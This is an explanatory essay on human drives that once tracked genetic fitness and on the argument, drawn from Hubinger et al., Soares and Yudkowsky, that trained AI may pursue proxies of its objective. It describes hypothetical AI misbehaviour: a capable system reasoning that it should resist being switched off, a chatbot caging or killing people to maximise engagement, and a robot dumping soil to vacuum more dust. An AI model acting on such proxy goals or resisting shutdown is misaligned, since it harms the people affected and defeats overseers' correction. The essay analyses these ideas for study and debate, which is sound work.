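# Human drives that once tracked genetic fitness, and what their failure under technology says about AI

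## What natural selection favours and why it works through proxies

Through natural selection, inherited variants that lead to more surviving descendants become more common over the generations. Natural selection gave humans, among much else, a liking for sweet tastes, sexual desire, a wish for status and tenderness towards small children. In the conditions under which these drives evolved, people who had them tended to leave more descendants. Technology has since weakened that connection in several cases, for example by letting people taste sweetness without taking in calories and have sex without conceiving. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers take this history as evidence about their own field, because they expect that a system trained for one goal may end up pursuing things that merely accompanied the goal in training.

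The comparison with AI depends on a difference between what natural selection favours and what animals could want. Selection favours whatever raises a gene's share of the next generation, but for nearly all of evolutionary history no animal could think about a gene's share, let alone want to raise it.

### Fitness as a relative measure

Most genes exist in more than one version, and the versions compete for the same place in the population's stock of genes. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) recount in *The Past Explains the Present* how the merging of Darwin's theory with Mendel's genetics turned evolution from an account of changing designs into a mathematics of changing gene frequencies, meaning each version's share of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population holds 100 copies of version A of a gene and 900 of version B, and that a generation later it holds 150 of A and 1,850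 of B. Version A has 50% more copies, but its share has fallen from 10% to 7.5%. Fitness, in the sense that matters for selection, is how much a gene or its carrier raises that gene's share of the next generations relative to rival versions. This is one reason biologists and AI researchers can dispute whether the number of living humans counts as a success for evolution.

Fitness is also an average. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons stresses that it is the number of offspring a type of design tends to produce, not the number a single animal has. Someone who dies childless in an avalanche may have had genes that tend to produce many offspring.

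Genes also reach the next generation through relatives. A sister carries many of the same variants, so a gene that makes its carrier help a sister can spread even if the helper has fewer children as a result. Inclusive fitness therefore counts an individual's own offspring plus the extra offspring its help gives to relatives, weighted by relatedness. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton gave the condition for helping to spread as rB > C, where C is the expected offspring the helper gives up, B is the extra expected offspring the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

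An example, again with invented numbers, shows why the rule works. A rare gene variant makes its carriers, who each have one copy, share food with a full sibling in a bad season. Each time, the helper loses one offspring and the sibling gains three, so rB is 1.5 and C is 1. After a hundred such acts, the helpers have lost 100 offspring, half of whom would have inherited the variant, so 50 copies are lost. The siblings have gained 300 offspring. Half of the siblings carry the variant and pass it to half their young, which adds 75 copies, for a net gain of 25. If the same food goes to first cousins, the gain falls to about 19 copies against the same loss of 50, and the variant dies out.

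Relatedness in this formula means sharing the gene variants that differ within a breeding population, not the total proportion of DNA in common. Only those variants can become more common relative to one another. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) points out that chimpanzees share about 95% of human genes, yet Hamilton's rule gives no one a reason to make sacrifices for them.

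### Why a drive evolved and what it makes an animal want

An animal doesn't need to know Hamilton's inequality to help others in line with it. *From Evolution to Behavior* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1987) treats the inequality as a limit on which mental mechanisms can spread. To behave within that limit, an animal needs some way to tell kin from strangers and some rule for acting on the difference. Cosmides and Tooby argue that selection can act on behaviour only through the mechanisms that produce it, much as it produced digestion by giving animals stomachs and enzymes.

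The herring gull is a simple example. A newly hatched chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's beak, which causes the parent to regurgitate food. Gulls have this response because chicks that pecked got fed, survived and passed it on. The chick is responding to the red spot rather than to food, and the parent feeds it without needing any concern for descendants. A proxy drive is a desire or liking of this kind, which selection favoured because acting on it tended to raise fitness, though its object is something other than fitness.

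Selection preserves whatever reproduces best, which from a distance looks like striving towards a goal, so people easily credit the animal with that goal. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to a human habit of explaining things by purposes, which affects even physicists, who will remark that a muon "wants" to decay. Symons thinks the mistake goes deep. A brain whose only rule was to maximise offspring would resemble a chess program whose only instruction was "win". Fitness-maximising as such, he writes, is "instantiated nowhere, neither in the design nor in the designer."

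The usual slogan for this position is that organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers", a phrase from Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Adaptation executors* illustrates it with taste. If human taste served fitness directly, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. They do not, because human taste still responds in ways that suited an earlier diet.

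Not everyone accepted this. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social behaviour within a species follows from one underlying rule, which is to maximise the number of offspring reared to maturity. Austin Hughes held that humans can read their social surroundings and adopt whatever strategy would best serve their inclusive fitness. Symons replied that people in industrial societies know they could have more children, can see others like themselves doing so, and choose otherwise. That is strong evidence that people are not motivated by fitness itself, but weaker evidence against the looser idea that animals behave *as if* they were maximising fitness. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* describes this looser idea as still widespread in biology. Tooby and Cosmides allow it as a modelling device. A biologist can predict how long a bird will feed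 at one bush by working out what would be best for it, and the prediction may succeed, but only where present conditions resemble those that shaped the bird's feeding rules.

### Why cheap cues were easier to evolve

An animal can act only on what it senses and remembers, and when it makes a choice it cannot sense or remember how many grandchildren it will have. Symons gives the example of men's attraction to women. A woman's fertility depends on her age, but selection could not have built a mechanism that detects age itself. It could only favour responses to visible features, perhaps skin texture, that reliably tracked age over many generations.

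The delay between an action and its effect on reproduction also makes fitness hard to learn from. In Yudkowsky's example, an animal eats sugary fruit in autumn, stores the sugar as fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. A simple learner could not connect the young with the fruit, but it can easily connect the pleasant taste with the tree the fruit came from. A brain that rewards sweetness therefore only needs to learn about the next few minutes, because natural selection has already tested the longer chain through the survival or death of its ancestors. Such brains existed for millions of years before human ancestors could reason about remote consequences, and once they could, they used that ability to pursue the rewards they already had. Adding planning to old appetites was a much smaller change than rebuilding motivation around inclusive fitness, a concept nobody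 had formulated before the twentieth century.

A cue also does not have to be right every time. Cosmides and Tooby note that a trait spreads if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, with each weighted by how often it occurs.

Tooby and Cosmides go further and argue that an all-purpose fitness-maximiser is impossible in principle. Any decision rule needs cues, and a cue is useful only in environments where it predicts some outcome. In another possible environment, the same cue predicts the opposite. A rule meant to succeed in every environment therefore couldn't rely on any cue and would have to choose at random.

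Incest avoidance appears to rely on a proxy. Humans seem to judge who is a sibling partly by who shared their earliest years, and to lose sexual interest in those people. This cue worked well for ancestral foragers because children who grew up together were usually relatives. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children spent those years together in small groups, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. The same rule would fail to prevent attraction between siblings who grew up apart.

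The kibbutz case shows a human mechanism following its cue after the cue had lost its meaning, whether or not the argument in principle holds. That argument rules out only a device that would work in all possible worlds. An animal could still have a plain wish for descendants and extensive knowledge of the one world it lives in, and Yudkowsky grants that such a creature is possible. On his account the obstacle was historical, because the knowledge did not exist and selection can only modify brains piecemeal.

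### The ancestral environment, and how much anyone knows about it

All of this depends on past conditions, which biologists call the environment of evolutionary adaptedness, or the ancestral environment. Tooby and Cosmides define it as a "statistical composite" of the conditions that a trait's carriers met while the trait was evolving, with each condition weighted by how often it occurred and how much it affected fitness. It is therefore not a particular savannah at a particular date, and every trait has its own. The conditions that shaped the eye, for example, are far older than those that shaped language. For the human mind as a whole, they use "Pleistocene" as shorthand, after the epoch that ended nearly 12,000 years ago. In their 1987 essay, they estimate that people spent over 99% of human evolutionary history as hunter-gatherers.

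Symons takes a modern environment to be novel if at least one feature to which a species is adapted has moved outside its historic range. Other features can stay the same. For example, gravity has not changed, and the light people see by has not changed in any way that matters.

Critics doubt that anyone knows enough about the ancestral environment for the concept to be useful. The anthropologist Paul Turke complained in 1990 that it cannot be observed directly and that writers who appeal to it tend to treat it as uniform. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists untestability and storytelling among the field's problems. Tooby and Cosmides answer that living bodies provide evidence of the past, since eyes show that our ancestors lived in light and immune systems show that they faced disease. They admit that this sounds circular, because they use adaptations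 to infer the past and the past to identify adaptations, but argue that enough overlapping inferences will establish both.

This argument is convincing for light and disease but much less so for social life. Tooby and Cosmides also treat male jealousy as evidence of female infidelity among human ancestors, but this inference works only if jealousy is an adaptation to infidelity, which a sceptic would question. Human evolution also continued after farming began. Tooby and Cosmides mention one later change, the ability of adults in herding peoples to digest milk, though they expect complex traits that involve many genes to change far more slowly. An argument about one drive may still require very little knowledge of prehistory. To say that sweetness was once a fair guide to nourishment, we need to know roughly what was sweet and that saccharine did not exist, but not how large foraging bands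 were or how their members chose mates.

### Gulls, beetles and beer bottles

An animal that responds to a cue should also respond to an object that carries the cue but lacks the thing it used to indicate. It may even respond more strongly to that object than to the real thing. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen offered birds dummies in place of natural objects such as eggs and beaks, and found that some exaggerated dummies drew a stronger response than the natural objects did. Such dummies are called supernormal stimuli.

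The best-known accidental case comes from Western Australia. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were at Dongara in September 1981, where male jewel beetles were flying a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. Two of the males landed on a discarded beer bottle and tried to mate with it. The scientists found more males on other bottles nearby and ran a small test, described in *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), an article that KUNC and WGBH both published. They stood four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two of the bottles had attracted six males in all. None left until someone removed it, and one stayed on while ants bit into his genitals. The bottles were long dry, so the beetles were not drawn by beer.

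Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that the males were attracted by the colour of the glass and the light reflecting from its small raised bumps, which resemble the pitted surface of the beetle's own wing-cases. The evidence is modest. The test used a few bottles and a few insects and offered no choice between a bottle and a live female, so it shows that the glass could start and sustain mating behaviour, but not that the males preferred it. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, one of the two researchers explains that males have reason to be undiscriminating, because sperm takes little to produce and an occasional mistake does a male little harm, whereas reproduction demands much more of a female. A loose rule for recognising females was good enough while nothing else in the desert looked like a very large female, but once there were bottles,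 following it could be fatal. Rentz recalls in the same interview that predatory ants dragged males off the bottles, and that pieces of beetle littered the ground around the more attractive ones.

The beetles had no part in making the bottles that people left there, and the resemblance was chance. Humans made sweeteners and contraceptives themselves, often specifically to have the pleasure without the consequence. Tooby and Cosmides describe growing technical knowledge as a growing ability to "fabricate situations that concentrate cues" that no longer bring their old benefit. Saccharine is one of their examples. Human planning still takes its goals from these cues, so better planning can widen the gap between a drive and its original effect.

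### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters. The training objective is the quantity that engineers set up training to raise or lower, such as the network's average error in predicting the next word of a text.

Gradient descent is the usual way to adjust a network's parameters. For each parameter, the computer works out how the error would change if that number rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. For example, with a parameter of 0.80, a step size of 0.01 and an error that rises by 2 units per unit increase in the parameter, the new value is 0.80 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.78. The objective is in the code that scores and adjusts the network, not in the network itself.

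Distribution shift happens when a system faces conditions different from those in which it was trained or selected. A network that learned to recognise animals from daytime photographs undergoes it when users give it pictures taken at night. The beetles underwent a biological form of it when bottles first appeared in the sand.

Inner misalignment occurs when a trained system has goals that differ from its training objective. The term applies only if the system has goals. Researchers have to establish this from the system's behaviour or internal workings, because two networks can score equally well on the same objective for quite different reasons.

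## The argument from human evolution to AI

The idea of inner misalignment came partly from thinking about human evolution. Some researchers used to call a trained system with aims of its own an "optimization daemon". In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) traced that name to discussions of humans and evolution, and wanted to replace it because it made the systems sound like people. Writers kept using the comparison with evolution after the name fell out of use. Between 2007 and 2025, a few writers turned an observation about human appetites into an argument that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Most of them had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which supported the 2019 paper.

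### Two essays from 2007

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which takes its title from Tooby and Cosmides, is about the difference between what a thing is for and what it does. Its main example is a screwdriver. The designer meant it to turn screws, but that intention was in the designer's head, not in the screwdriver. A Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, and a child who finds it may use it as a chisel. Similarly, a taste bud is only a chemical sensor wired to the brain's reward system. In a rich country, it can lead people to eat so much chocolate that they gain weight, go on fewer dates and have fewer children.

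In *Thou Art Godshatter*, from the same year, Yudkowsky contrasts natural selection's piecemeal changes with how a human engineer works. After building a planning brain, an engineer would have seen the chance to discard the old rewards and state the goal once. Under selection, the single criterion of genetic fitness "splintered into a thousand shards of desire".

Neither essay is about training AI systems. The explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter* even seems to favour AI developers, since they are the sort of engineers Yudkowsky contrasts with evolution. To apply the human case to machines, someone had to explain why proxies would appear even without evolution's clumsiness.

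### Evolution as an outer optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search, so it is not an optimiser, although the person who designed it was. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If it finds a network that is also an optimiser, they call gradient descent the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word that they translate as "below".

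The relationship between them takes two lines of mathematics. Let B be the training objective, M the network's own objective, θ the network's parameters and π a way of behaving. Then:

- π(θ) is the behaviour π that gives the highest expected M, for a network with parameters θ.
- θ* is the setting of θ that gives the highest expected B for the behaviour π(θ).

Training scores only behaviour, so any M will survive training if it leads to behaviour that does well on B in the training environment.

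The paper illustrates its argument with evolution, whose base objective is roughly inclusive fitness. Most organisms, including plants, carry out responses already fixed by selection, but human brains also search and plan in pursuit of their own objectives. A decision not to have children may be a case where those objectives conflict with evolution's. A footnote says that the analogy is not expected to "live up to intense scrutiny". The paper offers it as an illustration and, "to some extent, an existence proof", and rests its case on other arguments.

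Training data are often consistent with goals other than the intended one. If an agent is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn the same score until they enter a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Training may not instill the intended goal even when the data show what it is. If a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives with the light, the timing shows that the reward is for the light. But a system that likes pressing the button presses it just as often as one that wants the light, so training does not favor either.

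Another argument is about computation. A system that wants the real objective must keep working out what would serve it, whereas a system with good proxies can start planning straight away. The paper gives the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to realise that doing so slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child that feels pain and wants to avoid it learns this at once. The paper predicts that this pressure towards proxies will be stronger in complex environments, where there is more to work out and more proxies are available.

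Neither argument depends on genes, so both could apply to neural networks. The authors caution that no complete theory yet predicts when a trained optimiser will have the wrong objective, and that genes specify a brain only indirectly, while training sets a network's parameters directly.

### The sharp left turn

Hubinger and colleagues warned that a system's abilities might carry over to new conditions while its objective did not. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, MIRI's president, predicted that this would happen. He expects some team to eventually build an AI that performs well far outside its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It may need no specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He calls this moment a "sharp left turn" and claims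 that the good behaviour developers trained into the system will not carry over with its abilities.

Soares describes the human case as his "central analogy". Unlike their ape ancestors, humans can reason about inclusive fitness, but they kept the same motives and invented condoms.

He also argues that abilities should spread more easily than values, because systems can learn the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many different tasks, which all share the same underlying logic. Systems that start in different places should therefore converge on competence. Their goals are a "free parameter", since the same competence can serve almost any goal and no comparably strong pressure moves their goals towards what the developers want. Greater competence may also undo earlier training. Developers might train a system to let them switch it off, but a more capable system could work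 out that it would achieve less of whatever it wants if they did.

Soares does not find an AI's understanding of human morality reassuring. He writes that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this gives little reason to expect a cleverer chimpanzee to be more willing than a cleverer squirrel to give up hunger and eat purely for fitness.

Much of this is assertion, and Soares says he is "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it". His view is also hard to test. He says people have already seen most of the early evidence he would expect, which he calls inconvenient. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of ability without such a turn, but he does not specify the levels. A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further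 than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AI systems will act and how closely people will supervise them. Its conclusion is still mostly pessimistic.

### Soares's three claims about humans and fitness

Some readers objected that people plainly do care about having children. Soares replied that the debate had mixed several claims together, and he separated three of them.

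Soares first claims that humans do not literally optimise for inclusive fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. He hopes this is uncontroversial, and tests it with imaginary cases. Few people would accept an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that calculates more accurately where to find safety and food. Nor would most parents think that almost everything of value had gone if their children moved into silicon bodies and no longer had genomes. Soares grants one counterargument, that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, because selection would already have produced it.

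The second claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. In ordinary life, caring about children is close to caring about genes, but the two can lead to very different outcomes once an agent has the power to pursue one of them to an extreme. The third claim is that minds do not become kind by default, so AI systems would not leave humanity a significant share of the universe out of a spirit of cooperation. Soares endorses this claim but does not argue for it there.

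None of the three claims gives the probability that training will produce an AI whose values partly overlap with human values in this way. The second claim starts by assuming that this could happen.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", compares AI training with human evolution and reuses the examples of ice cream and contraception from the 2007 essays. The book also uses the example of sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that developers cannot put a desire to help people directly into an AI. They can only train it through outward signs, such as people expressing approval. An AI with more control over its surroundings might then drug people to make them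 express happiness. Or it might have some odd internal preference best satisfied by something as unlike human flourishing as sucralose is unlike sugar.

The book uses the peacock's tail to make a different point, that the goals of a trained AI may be as hard to predict as the tail would have been. The tail makes it easier for predators to see the bird and harder for the bird to flee, and nobody could have predicted it from the rules of natural selection alone.

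Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this argument with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to maximise users' engagement. Scott Alexander summarises the versions of the story in his 2025 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the simplest, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat delightedly all day. With a minor complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the humans. With a larger one, it finds that strings of nonsense trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation does, so it spends eternity receiving them. With the biggest, it prefers angry partners, for no reason anyone could have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares regard even this as no stranger than what happened to humans. The stories clarify what they mean, but they are fiction and provide no evidence that such an outcome is likely.

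Soares also used the analogy to question how much good behaviour in training can prove. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, he imagines an observer of early humans weighing two theories. One is that humans care about reproduction itself, and the other is that they care about things that currently lead to reproduction and will invent birth control once they have the technology. Both theories predict that cleverer humans will have more surviving children in the ancestral environment, so watching them succeed cannot show which is right, though a perceptive observer might get a hint from seeing people gorge on honeycomb. Soares argues that an AI would likewise be helpful in training whether it wanted to help or wanted something that overlapped with helping. By the same reasoning, helpfulness is not evidence of a hidden aim either, so he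 relies on cases where systems misbehave, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions.

### The argument in premises

None of these authors presents the whole argument as a list, but together their writings support the following version.

1. Natural selection favoured inherited variants according to their effect on inclusive fitness, and it acted only on results.
2. It produced humans, who can plan, and whose goals are things that accompanied fitness in the ancestral environment.
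3. In that environment, pursuing those goals usually raised fitness, so human behaviour looked much as it would have if people had wanted fitness.
4. When humans gained new knowledge and tools, they used them to pursue the same goals, sometimes at the expense of fitness. Learning about fitness did not make them want it.
5. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant way, because it adjusts a system according to measured results and does not write in a goal.
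6. A capable AI that gradient descent has trained may therefore have goals that only accompanied the training objective in training.
7. If the AI becomes much more capable, it will pursue those goals in ways that are disastrous for people.

The first four premises are about human beings, and each needs support from biology and history. The fifth connects human evolution to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that evolution and AI development are the same process. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, describes major differences and advises care with even narrow biological analogies. The sixth and seventh are conclusions, and the word "may" in the sixth leaves open how likely the mismatch is.

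### How more capability could widen the gap

One of Hubinger and colleagues' examples shows how greater ability can turn a harmless mismatch into a serious one. They imagine a cleaning robot that wants as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so its owner is satisfied. The robot then moves to a house with a potted plant, which holds far more soil than the floor has dust. Its goal has not changed, but it now empties the pot onto the carpet and vacuums up the soil. A less capable robot that couldn't reach the pot would have kept cleaning the floor, while a more capable one that could order goods might have large amounts of soil delivered.

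The robot always takes the option that yields the most dust, so gaining an option without losing any can never reduce the dust it collects. The floor can still get dirtier, because cleanliness was never part of the choice. It stayed clean in training because the options that yielded the most dust also happened to keep it clean. The humans in premise 4 did something similar when they used technology to create new options for themselves. In *A lot of people want kids*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that future people with still more technology would probably make even fewer copies of their genes.

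New options do not always have this effect. A stronger motor would let the robot collect more dust and leave its owner a cleaner floor, and farming gave humans more food and let them raise more children. The gap widens only when the agent finds an option that satisfies the drive better without the old outcome. An agent that looks hard enough is likely to find such an option if one exists, unless someone notices and stops it. If the agent's goal were the intended one, more capability would make it better at achieving what its developers wanted. The mechanism therefore depends on an existing mismatch and does not show that training will create one.

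The argument also does not require a sudden leap in AI abilities. Soares's sharp left turn combines the claims that abilities will jump and that values will not follow, and the second could be true without the first. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he says that his views do not depend on superintelligence arriving at a single moment or on AI systems improving themselves.

### Three conclusions of different strength

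People who cite human evolution in debates about AI may be drawing any of three conclusions, and evidence for one may give little support to another.

The weak conclusion is that selecting for something can produce agents that do not want it. A single clear case is enough to establish this, and humans appear to be one. Symons observed that people in industrial societies know they could have more children and choose not to, which is good evidence that humans are such a case. Hubinger and colleagues meant this conclusion when they spoke of an existence proof, and it is close to the claim that Soares hopes is uncontroversial. The human case shows that this can happen under natural selection. To show that it can also happen under gradient descent, we need either the fifth premise or an actual trained network with the wrong goal.

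The human case provides much less support for the middle conclusion, that training should be *expected* to produce correlates of its objective, because one species is one data point. The billions of people now alive are not separate trials, since they inherited most of their drives from the same ancestors. Other animals have proxy drives too, but none could have understood fitness and chosen it, so they cannot show what an agent does when it understands the objective. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a probability from few trials, gives 1/2 before any trial and 2/3 after one trial that goes the predicted way. Even that modest increase assumes that AI training is another trial of the same kind.

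Evidence from many trained AI systems would be better support, as would a general explanation of why optimisation produces proxies. The arguments about ambiguous data and the amount of computation needed are attempts at such an explanation. Hubinger and colleagues hedge the middle conclusion, writing that there "might be pressure" towards proxies in complex environments. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident in it.

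The strong conclusion is that greater capability will make the mismatch disastrous. It requires the middle conclusion and several further claims: that the system keeps its mistaken goals as it becomes more able, that nobody corrects them in time, that it gains power over the things people need, and that its goals leave no room for people. Humans provide some evidence for the first claim, because learning about evolution did not change what they wanted, but none for the others. Natural selection had no engineers watching for mistakes, and it cannot be harmed when people use contraception. Soares accepts that human developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee problems and adjust the training. For the last claim, he argues that happy and healthy people are not the best means to almost any goal an AI might have, and that even an AI that cared about us slightly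 might remake us as humans remade wolves into dogs.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that any superhuman AI people build with roughly current methods and understanding kills everyone, though they add that their book's title does not express complete certainty. Alexander finds the basic case for danger reasonable and praises the book's chapters on misalignment, but he puts the probability of catastrophe below 25%. He estimates MIRI's figure at about 95 to 99%.

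## Sweet taste, processed food and sweeteners

The liking for sweetness is a good test of the argument's first four premises, which are about people, because biologists know which receptor detects sugar and which animals have lost it, and nutrition researchers have run controlled trials of modern food. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Soares gives the usual account, that enjoying sugary and fatty food led people to eat healthily in the ancestral environment, and then they invented Oreos. There is strong evidence that sweetness once went with useful energy, fairly good evidence that modern food harms health, and much less evidence that it lowers fitness.

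### The sweet receptor

Taste receptors are proteins on cells in the taste buds. In humans, two of them, T1R2 and T1R3, join to form the sweet receptor, as *The avian taste system* describes. T1R3 can also join with T1R1 to form the savoury receptor, which responds to amino acids, the building blocks of protein. The sweet receptor responds to molecules of a suitable shape, whatever their energy content.

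Sugar supplies energy, so a receptor for it should help an animal that eats fruit but do little for one that eats only meat. Cats, as expected, are indifferent to sugar. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traced this to a broken copy of the gene for T1R2. According to *Cats and Carbohydrates*, cats cannot tell sugar water from plain water, and recordings from their facial nerve show no response to sugar. Lions have the same broken gene.

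A single species could have lost the gene by accident, so the pattern across many species is better evidence. Policarpo, Baldwin and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire*, searched more than 1,500 vertebrate genomes and found 25 separate losses of the T1R2 gene among mammals. Seventeen were on meat-eating branches of the family tree, six on plant-eating branches and two on omnivorous branches. The gene is missing in 63 of the 117 meat-eating mammals, and simulations confirmed that meat-eaters were significantly more likely to lose it than plant-eaters. *From the ultrasonic to the infrared* describes a comparison of 42 bat species in which the gene was intact in all except three vampire bats, which live on blood.

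The probable explanation is that mutations break genes in every species, but fruit-eaters with a broken sweet receptor find less energy and leave fewer young, so the mutation disappears. In a strict meat-eater the mutation does no harm and can spread by chance. This takes time, which may be why some meat-eaters still have the gene. *A Matter of Taste* gives ferrets and Canadian otters as examples. *Unexpected loss of TAS1R1–TAS1R3 umami taste receptor function in carnivorous Lyncodontini mustelids* treats such mismatches as compatible with the explanation because the loss takes time. It is therefore hard to refute the explanation with any one species, and the case for it depends mostly on the statistics.

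Evolution can also restore a sense for sugar. The ancestors of birds lost T1R2, probably when they were meat-eating dinosaurs, but hummingbirds, which live mainly on nectar, regained the ability to taste sugar through changes to their savoury receptor. In *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* (2022), Cockburn, Ko and colleagues dated the change by reconstructing the receptors of two extinct birds and testing them in the laboratory. The receptor of the last common ancestor of hummingbirds and swifts, which lived about 42 million years ago or earlier, responded only to amino acids, while that of the ancestor of all living hummingbirds, which lived at least 22 million years ago, also responded to sugars. Songbirds acquired a similar ability independently.

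The reconstructed hummingbird receptor also responded to sucralose, a synthetic sweetener. The team then offered wild hummingbirds very strong solutions of single amino acids. The birds took long drinks of the three that activate their receptor most strongly, much as they do with sugar water, but did not prefer proline, which does not activate it, to plain water. Their preferences seem to follow whatever activates the receptor, as one would expect of a proxy drive.

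### Honey in a forager's diet

The history of the receptor shows that finding sugar was useful to some animals, but not how much sugar early humans ate. The diets of living foragers give some indication. About 150 of the roughly 1,000 Hadza in northern Tanzania still live mostly by hunting and gathering. *Oral health in transition* (Crittenden, Sorrentino et al., 2017) combines two detailed estimates of the diet in their bush camps. Wild plants supply 46–53% of the calories, game 32–35%, honey and bee larvae 11–15%, and farmed food no more than 8%. Scientific American's *Honey Makes Up Nearly 20 Percent of Diet in Tanzanian Group* gives a higher figure for honey.

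Hadza men and women both rank honey as their favourite food, and *Honey, Hadza, hunter-gatherers, and human evolution* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2014) calls it the most energy-dense food in nature. Men often climb tall baobab trees to raid the hives of stinging bees, and they eat much of what they find on the spot. *Eat First, Share Later* (Berbesque, Wood and colleagues, 2016) found that honey made up 85% of the calories men consumed while out of camp. Among the Efe of the Congo, honey can provide 80% of all calories, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Humans, the Honey Hunters*.

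For foragers like the Hadza, preferring the sweetest food usually means preferring the food richest in energy. The Hadza are an imperfect guide to the distant past, however. Marlowe and colleagues think the earliest human ancestors gathered less honey than modern foragers do, though more than other apes.

Honey also harmed health before factories existed. Crittenden and colleagues examined the teeth of 75 Hadza adults and found more decay in men who lived in the bush than in men who lived in villages and ate mostly farmed food. They attributed this mainly to honey, and perhaps to tobacco and marijuana. Selection will still favour a taste for honey that rots teeth if the energy it brings in matters more.

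### An eater who always picks the sweetest item

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an eater needs about 300 kilocalories (kcal) at each sitting and always takes the single sweetest item. The wild menu, from least to most sweet, is leaves (30 kcal), a tuber (150), figs (250) and honey (600). Honey is available at one sitting in ten, and the other foods are always available. Over ten sittings, the eater takes figs nine times and honey once, averaging 0.9 × 250 + 0.1 × 600 = 285 kcal, which is close to its needs. Picking at random would give about 155. The eater always gets the item with the most energy, even though it chooses by sweetness alone.

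Technology can then change the menu in three ways. Here each new item stays on the menu when the next one arrives.

| Menu | Sweetest item | Energy per sitting |
|---|---|---|
| Wild | Figs, or honey one time in ten | 285 kcal on average |
| Honey at every sitting | Honey | 600 kcal |
| A slightly sweeter cake of sugar and fat | Cake | 900 kcal |
| A still sweeter drink with no calories | Drink | 0 kcal |

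When honey becomes abundant, sweetness is still a good guide to energy, but the eater now gets twice what it needs. The cake is only a little sweeter than honey but has 50% more energy. When the drink is added, it is the sweetest item but has no energy, so the eater would do better to choose at random, which would now give about 320 kcal. Real people get hungry, remember what filled them up and read labels, so only trials can show how each change affects them.

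### Cheap sugar

Sweet food used to take effort to find. In a trial reported in *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation* (Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues, 2025), volunteers drank 75 g of sugar, or about 300 kcal, in two minutes. A Hadza man gathering honey may have to climb a tree and face a swarm of bees to get as much.

The share of sugar in the diet may have changed less than the effort needed to get it. In a British trial by Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, participants usually got 10.1% of their energy from free sugars, which are sugars added to food plus those in honey, syrups and juice. The Hadza get at least that share from honey and larvae, although larvae also contain protein and fat, and people tend to under-report what they eat. The trial recruited only people who were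 overweight or obese, whereas obesity and diabetes are rare among the Hadza, according to *Dietary Transitions and Health Outcomes in Four Populations*.

Whether a sugary diet makes people fat therefore depends on how they live. The Hadza walk and climb for their food, and they can't buy more honey when it runs out. People in rich countries also eat their sugar in different foods. *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology* estimates that about 90% of the energy from added sugar in the American diet comes from ultra-processed food.

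### Trials of ultra-processed food

"Ultra-processed food" is a term from the Nova classification, which sorts foods by how much industrial processing they undergo. The term refers to industrial mixtures of food extracts and additives, such as sweets, many breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread.

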